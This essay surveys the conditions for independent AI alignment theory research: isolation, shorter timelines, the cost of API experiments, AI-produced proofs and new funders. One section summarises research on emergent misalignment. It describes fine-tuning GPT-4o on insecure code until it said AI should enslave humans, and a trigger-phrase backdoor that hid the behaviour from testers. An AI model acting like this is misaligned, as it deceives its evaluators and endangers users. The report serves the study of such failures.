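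But publishing doesn't guarantee a response. The same report quotes Habryka's earlier concerns about AI Safety Camp, a programme where newcomers work together on research projects. Everyone at its second camp had produced a paper, some code or something similar, but as far as he could see, no alignment researcher had commented on any of it. He suspected the formats were part of the reason, because a code repository takes a long time to read.

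A group can also be isolated from everyone else. In *We are confused about agency*, Wyeth, a member of the agent foundations community, criticised a loner attitude that values cleverness over scholarship and underestimates the slow progress of universities. He thought economics, statistics, learning theory and other fields probably already contained most of the concepts needed to explain agency. One respondent, however, had searched several fields and found little. Wyeth also wanted researchers to choose the confusions that matter for safety, and suspected that people often use curiosity as an excuse not to.

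People have tried several remedies. In 2022 Shimi ran Refine, an incubator that brought a small group of conceptual researchers together for a few months, but it ran only once. One participant, Tamsin Leake, had a grant from the LTFF and later founded a small organisation for agent foundations. In *Orthogonal*, Leake described several researchers who intended to work there full time and hoped to exchange ideas with MIRI. The PIBBSS programme supports basic research, some of which is unlikely to succeed. A donor who gave it $25,000 argued in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that such work might be critical if alignment turns out harder than expected.

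AFFINE's seminar in 2026 brought thirty people together for a month. Good mentors were scarce, so the organisers built an app where participants could offer to explain topics to one another. They told participants that nobody would judge them on output. At first participants didn't believe this and kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. A month after the seminar, participants were still in touch with 7.3 of the others on average, and they gave it 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. This is good evidence that the seminar reduced isolation. The organisers admit they can't measure their main aim, getting people to think freely about the whole problem.

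Resolution offers its staff salaries and colleagues, but it doesn't currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring. Its founders worry that hiring the experienced researchers whom other organisations need may make things worse for people who need mentoring. Gillen's team hopes to take on interns and junior researchers later.

Leake, Shimi and Demski all found a way to keep working, but announcements tend to name people like them. Their cases can't show how many other grant recipients gave up, or whether isolation was the reason.

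### Less time for slow research

A long project is worth less if advanced AI may arrive before it finishes, and forecasts have shortened. For example, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raised its author's estimate of the probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

If a theory will be ready at the end of 2028 and will be useless if full automation comes first, it had an 85% chance of being in time on the old forecast and has slightly more than 70% on the new one. That cuts its expected value by less than a fifth, which is a weak reason to abandon a promising idea. But few theorists expect to finish so soon. Altair thought he might need several more years just to reach a theory that makes strong claims. Somebody would then have to test it, adapt it to real systems and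 persuade developers to use it.

Wyeth changed direction for this reason. In 2025 he had doubted that language models were progressing as fast as they seemed. By the middle of that year he thought the chance of human-level AI within a few years was below 50%, but high enough that he should publish safety research quickly and worry less about an academic career. In 2026 he lost a bet about AI progress and came to think very short timelines were more likely than not. The AIXI Labs announcement says he is moving away from "curiosity-driven agent foundations" towards more direct safety research.

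Wyeth hasn't given up theory, since AIXI is a theoretical subject. But he now wants results sooner, and the new organisation is hiring machine learning researchers. One reason he gave for the change was that his ideas about the limits of language models had not predicted events well. He had also begun to doubt that expertise in AIXI helped much in forecasting AI progress. So he did get some clear feedback on his thinking, but it came from watching AI companies, not from his mathematics.

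AFFINE's organisers draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same progress. AI models are becoming very good at precisely stated problems, such as proving a given theorem. If that continues, they argue, the scarce skill will be finding the right questions, and people will need that skill to judge whether AI-produced alignment research is any good. This is a reason to learn to think about foundations now, but it depends on people having enough time to use what they learn.

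Gillen is less hopeful. He thinks agent foundations, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying superintelligence generally matters more than technical work. He and his colleagues are continuing their work anyway, because somebody may need the knowledge if there turns out to be more time.

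## Low-cost experiments, AI help with theory, and new funders, 2023 to 2026

People who can't afford chips can still run experiments. AI companies sell access through an API, which lets customers use a model over the internet while it runs on the company's computers. A short program sends text to the model and saves the answers. An experiment like this can show within days that an idea is wrong, which theorists can rarely do. Wentworth argues, however, that quick feedback draws people to questions that don't matter.

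### What an experiment costs

Suppose a researcher suspects that models agree with false statements more readily when the user claims to be an expert. The researcher writes 500 prompts that each contain a false statement and a claim of expertise, plus a control version of each prompt without the claim. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a program collects 20 answers to each one. A second model grades the answers by written rules, and the researcher checks some of the grades by hand. If the models agree clearly more often when the user claims expertise, the claim is the likely cause, since the two sets of prompts are otherwise identical.

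Testing five models on the main prompts takes 50,000 calls. A token is a piece of text slightly shorter than the average English word. If each prompt is 500 tokens long and each answer is 300, the calls use 25 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens when it came out in October 2025. At those prices, the calls cost $25 + $75 = $100. The control prompts cost another $100, and grading adds about $100 if the grader reads 1,000 tokens per answer and returns only a score. The whole experiment costs about $300.

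Larger models cost more. Claude Opus 4.5, released a month later, was five times as expensive. Providers also charge for the reasoning that many models do before they answer, and 3,000 tokens of it per answer would add $750 to the cost of the main prompts alone, even at Haiku's price. But Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Researchers who always need the newest models save less.

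Even $1,500 is much less than several months' rent and food cost. Cheap experiments, like theory, remove the need for chips, but the researcher still needs a grant, a job or savings.

### Emergent misalignment

Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues used this service for *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), one of the most influential studies of the kind. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which was one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so.

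They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably a fairer measure of how far the effect spreads.

The controls make the study convincing. Models stayed well behaved when fine-tuned on secure code, or on the same insecure code requested for a harmless reason, such as a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the insecure code as well as the code itself. Another model, trained to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared, gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found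 nothing wrong.

OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens to fine-tune GPT-4o. If examples averaged 300 tokens, one pass through the data cost about $45, and forty runs would have cost less than $2,000. The team also fine-tuned open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Fine-tuning those models does require access to a chip.

An independent researcher could have paid for the main experiment, but only one of the eight authors, Nathan Labenz, was listed as independent. The others came from the nonprofit Truthful AI, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. Most people at MIRI's early workshops were also affiliated with an institution.

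Other researchers soon followed up. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in open-weight models with as few as half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI identified patterns of internal activity in GPT-4o associated with misaligned characters, and showed that changing one of them could strengthen or weaken the effect. Betley's team couldn't have done this with GPT-4o, because API customers can see the model's answers but not its weights, the numbers that determine those answers.

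### The limits of paid access

Outside researchers can't see the weights of closed models, a lasting handicap that open-weight models reduce. Providers also decide how long a model stays available. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model used in about a hundred academic papers, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023). OpenAI then agreed to keep Codex available to researchers. A provider can also update a model without changing its name, so that nobody can repeat the original experiment exactly.

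Results may not carry over from one model to another either. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in GPT-4o mini, the cheaper version of the model they studied. If they had tested only that version to save money, they would probably have missed the effect. The same problem affects anyone who draws conclusions about future systems from current ones.

Popular topics are also crowded. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) links to about 800 papers, posts and other items. It lists 18 outputs on removing dangerous knowledge from models and estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time people work on that topic. It estimates that more than 500 people at AI companies work on adjusting models' behaviour after their initial training. If a newcomer has an obvious idea for a prompt experiment, a team with better access may well have tried it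 already.

### Career advice since 2023

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the standard case for starting with experiments. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), he told newcomers to find a mentor if they could and to choose work with fast feedback, especially if they had no mentor. He thought people with first-year university mathematics could begin research on deep learning and learn the rest as they went, though they needed to be able to code.

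Ngo advised junior researchers who wanted to do conceptual work to assume it was useless until somebody turned it into code or theorems, and to expect to do that themselves. The main exception was research into how AI might cause a catastrophe, though he thought most of that work was too vague as well. He also listed Wentworth's research on natural abstractions among the directions that newcomers overrated.

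But he didn't tell everyone to avoid theory. He counted theorems as results, and he was excited about the work of Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant. He thought even partial success in alignment theory could matter a lot, but the work seemed to him to require exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine learning and good philosophical judgement. Those requirements exclude most newcomers, including many who would enjoy the work.

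Some of this advice is out of date. AI assistants now write much of the code for a simple experiment, so weak programming is less of an obstacle. Fine-tuning has also become cheaper for some researchers. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in credits for its training service to people doing safety research on open-weight models. The credits pay for compute but not living costs.

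The clearest argument for conceptual work over experiments came in 2026 from the sole manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund, a small new fund. Corrigibility is, roughly, an AI system's disposition to help people find and correct its flaws. Many applicants wanted to test whether current language models would behave incorrigibly, which the manager considered easy and not very interesting. Almost nobody proposed philosophical work or a mathematical definition of corrigibility, though the manager thought that finding and explaining new insights was one of the most valuable things an individual could do.

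That advice applies to one topic where the basic concepts are still unclear, so it doesn't overturn Ngo's. But it suggests that the easiest experiments have become so common that good theory may now stand out more.

### AI help with theory

The most detailed reply to the 2026 LessWrong question *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* appears to be Wentworth's, since its author works with a "David" whom another reader took to be David Lorell. David was trying to hand tasks to language models about once a day. The models were best at finding known facts relevant to the problem, and occasionally they combined a few into a conceptually simple but technically dense proof. For anything new they were "almost always useless" and produced relevant-sounding sentences that made no sense.

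In a later reply, the same person said AI had begun to speed up the pair's coding dramatically, though it had mediocre taste. They were still testing the newer models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. These were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but it was too soon to judge their help with new theory.

By autumn 2026, AI was clearly producing new mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is as hard as solving some famously difficult problems exactly. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

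However, the conjecture was a precise statement that Subhash Khot had published in 2002, and it was clear what would count as a proof. OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. With such a checker, an AI system can make thousands of attempts, discard the failures and learn from the successes. Nobody has a similar program for checking whether a definition captures what a researcher cares about.

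Lean would accept correct theorems about a useless definition, and only someone who knows what the concept is for can tell that it is useless. Wentworth's definition of a natural latent, for example, has two conditions. Two parts of a system must be independent once the latent is known (mediation), and each part alone must be enough to work out the latent (redundancy). Dropping either condition makes the definition useless. With only mediation, the first part would itself qualify as a latent, because anyone who already knows it learns nothing more from seeing it again. With only redundancy, the number 7 would qualify, because it is known without looking at either part.

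Quick AI-generated proofs can still help theorists choose definitions. An assistant that finds a definition's trivial cases in a minute helps a theorist spot a bad idea early, and it can work out the consequences of ten candidate definitions instead of one. But a proof can't show that the remaining definition fits real AI systems, so the assistant speeds up the part of the work where theorists already had decent feedback.

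One recent theory project came out of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, where Ngo mentored its author. The first post, *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, treats a person at different times as several players in a game who may not trust one another. For example, someone might fail to make a credible threat because they doubt that their future self will carry it out when doing so would hurt them. The author had "substantial AI assistance" with the mathematics in the sequel, *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026). The sequel also has a section on confusions about what it would mean for a player to be coherent over time, and gives only a tentative definition.

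AI may get better at such judgements too. The Corrigibility Research Fund's manager read over 100 applications and had Claude assess 93 of them separately. They disagreed about whether the applicant was promising in 21% of cases, and the manager usually came to agree with Claude. But most applications were easy rejections, and the manager noted that labelling every applicant "not promising" would have matched his judgements more often than Claude's assessments did. Claude also gave applicants too much credit when their code did what they said it did, although the manager was worried about other kinds of deception.

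Theory may now require compute too if the best tools are expensive or unreleased. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic spent a year on a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to *anaguma's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, OpenAI researchers then told Buckmaster that an internal model had produced a proof. A theorist working alone who tries to be first to prove a well-known statement may now be beaten by a company with a private model.

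People can still study a badly understood problem with a notebook, and they may be better off choosing one that nobody has yet stated precisely enough for an AI to work on. Falling prices should also help. If prices for this kind of work fell at Epoch AI's rate, a proof that cost $1,000 to produce would cost about $77 a year later and $6 a year after that. But this helps only if companies release the models, and someone else may get the result first while a researcher waits for prices to fall.

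### Who pays now

The Long-Term Future Fund, which funded Wentworth's early work, has since closed. It made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in total, according to EA Funds, the programme that housed it. The average grant was about $43,000, enough to support one person for some months.

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained the decision in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. AI safety had few other funders in 2017 but many more by 2026, and the managers had other work they thought more valuable. Parikh also doubted that full-time grantmakers gain the deep knowledge needed to spot good ideas that others overlook, because they spend too little time doing research or building organisations.

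His remaining reason was that some of the grants that excited him most, such as grants to individuals, including independent researchers, were legally complex or risky for the fund's parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. They took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself limiting what he would consider to fit the charity's needs. He thought the charity was making a reasonable trade-off, but he didn't want to keep making it himself.

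The fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers kept control of roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, and gave about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. They thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, which was certainly true of its grants to theorists, so they chose not to pass on the old name.

The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and accepts applications from anyone at any time, including individuals. It expects most grants to be below $150,000 and most of them to achieve little, with a few large successes making up for the rest. That tolerance of failure should suit theorists, but the fund's main aim, getting new organisations started, is less helpful to a theorist who wants to think alone for a year. EA Funds argues that a great deal of money from AI fortunes is coming and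 that the field lacks organisations able to spend it, while it already has many programmes for developing people.

EA Funds promised a first report on the fund's grants before the end of 2026. Until it appears, the fund's stated priorities are the main guide to how theorists' applications will fare.

Oliver Habryka, who had written up several of the old fund's grants to theorists, started Lightcone Commons, a platform for donors. Evaluators rank projects in the order they think each should be funded. Donors choose which evaluators to follow, or rank projects themselves, and split the cost when they want to fund the same project. Individuals can apply, and applicants mainly describe what they are doing, what they would do with the money and who is involved. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, including about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund.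 The evaluators included Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, so some of the people assessing theorists' applications would have known the field.

The platform had decided its first-round grants by mid-November. One evaluator, whose rankings directed about $5 million, published an account in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). About 53% of that money went to policy, 26% to improving how people reason and share information, 17% to advocacy and 4% to AI safety work. None of the recipients named in the account is an individual theorist. This evaluator trusted safety research less than most of the others did and made unusual choices, so the round as a whole may have given theory a larger share. Outsiders can't easily judge the round's full results because some recipients asked to stay private, and the evaluator said the platform's headline figures left out hidden grants.

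Personal connections still matter in the new system. Between 30% and 40% of the money this evaluator directed went to people the evaluator was close to or had another clear conflict of interest with, and the evaluator disclosed these conflicts to the donors. An open form makes it easier for strangers to apply, but they still need someone influential to rank them highly.

The Corrigibility Research Fund is the most explicit about wanting theory, but it is small. It planned to give $50,000 to $150,000 in its first round, and applicants asked for more than $2.4 million. The typical request was $25,000. The manager looks for outsiders who were interested in the subject before the fund existed, and marks down applications that AI has obviously written. He admits this may exclude brilliant outsiders who lack the context to write a compelling application. For the second round, he moved applications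 to Lightcone Commons, where other donors can see them.

All these funders may depend on the AI industry. Lightcone Commons expected $10 million of its first round from Jaan Tallinn, who also paid for Wentworth's 2025 grant, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's wealth is heavily exposed to AI. If the value of AI companies collapsed, independent researchers could lose several sources of money at once, just as slower AI progress gave them more time to finish their work.
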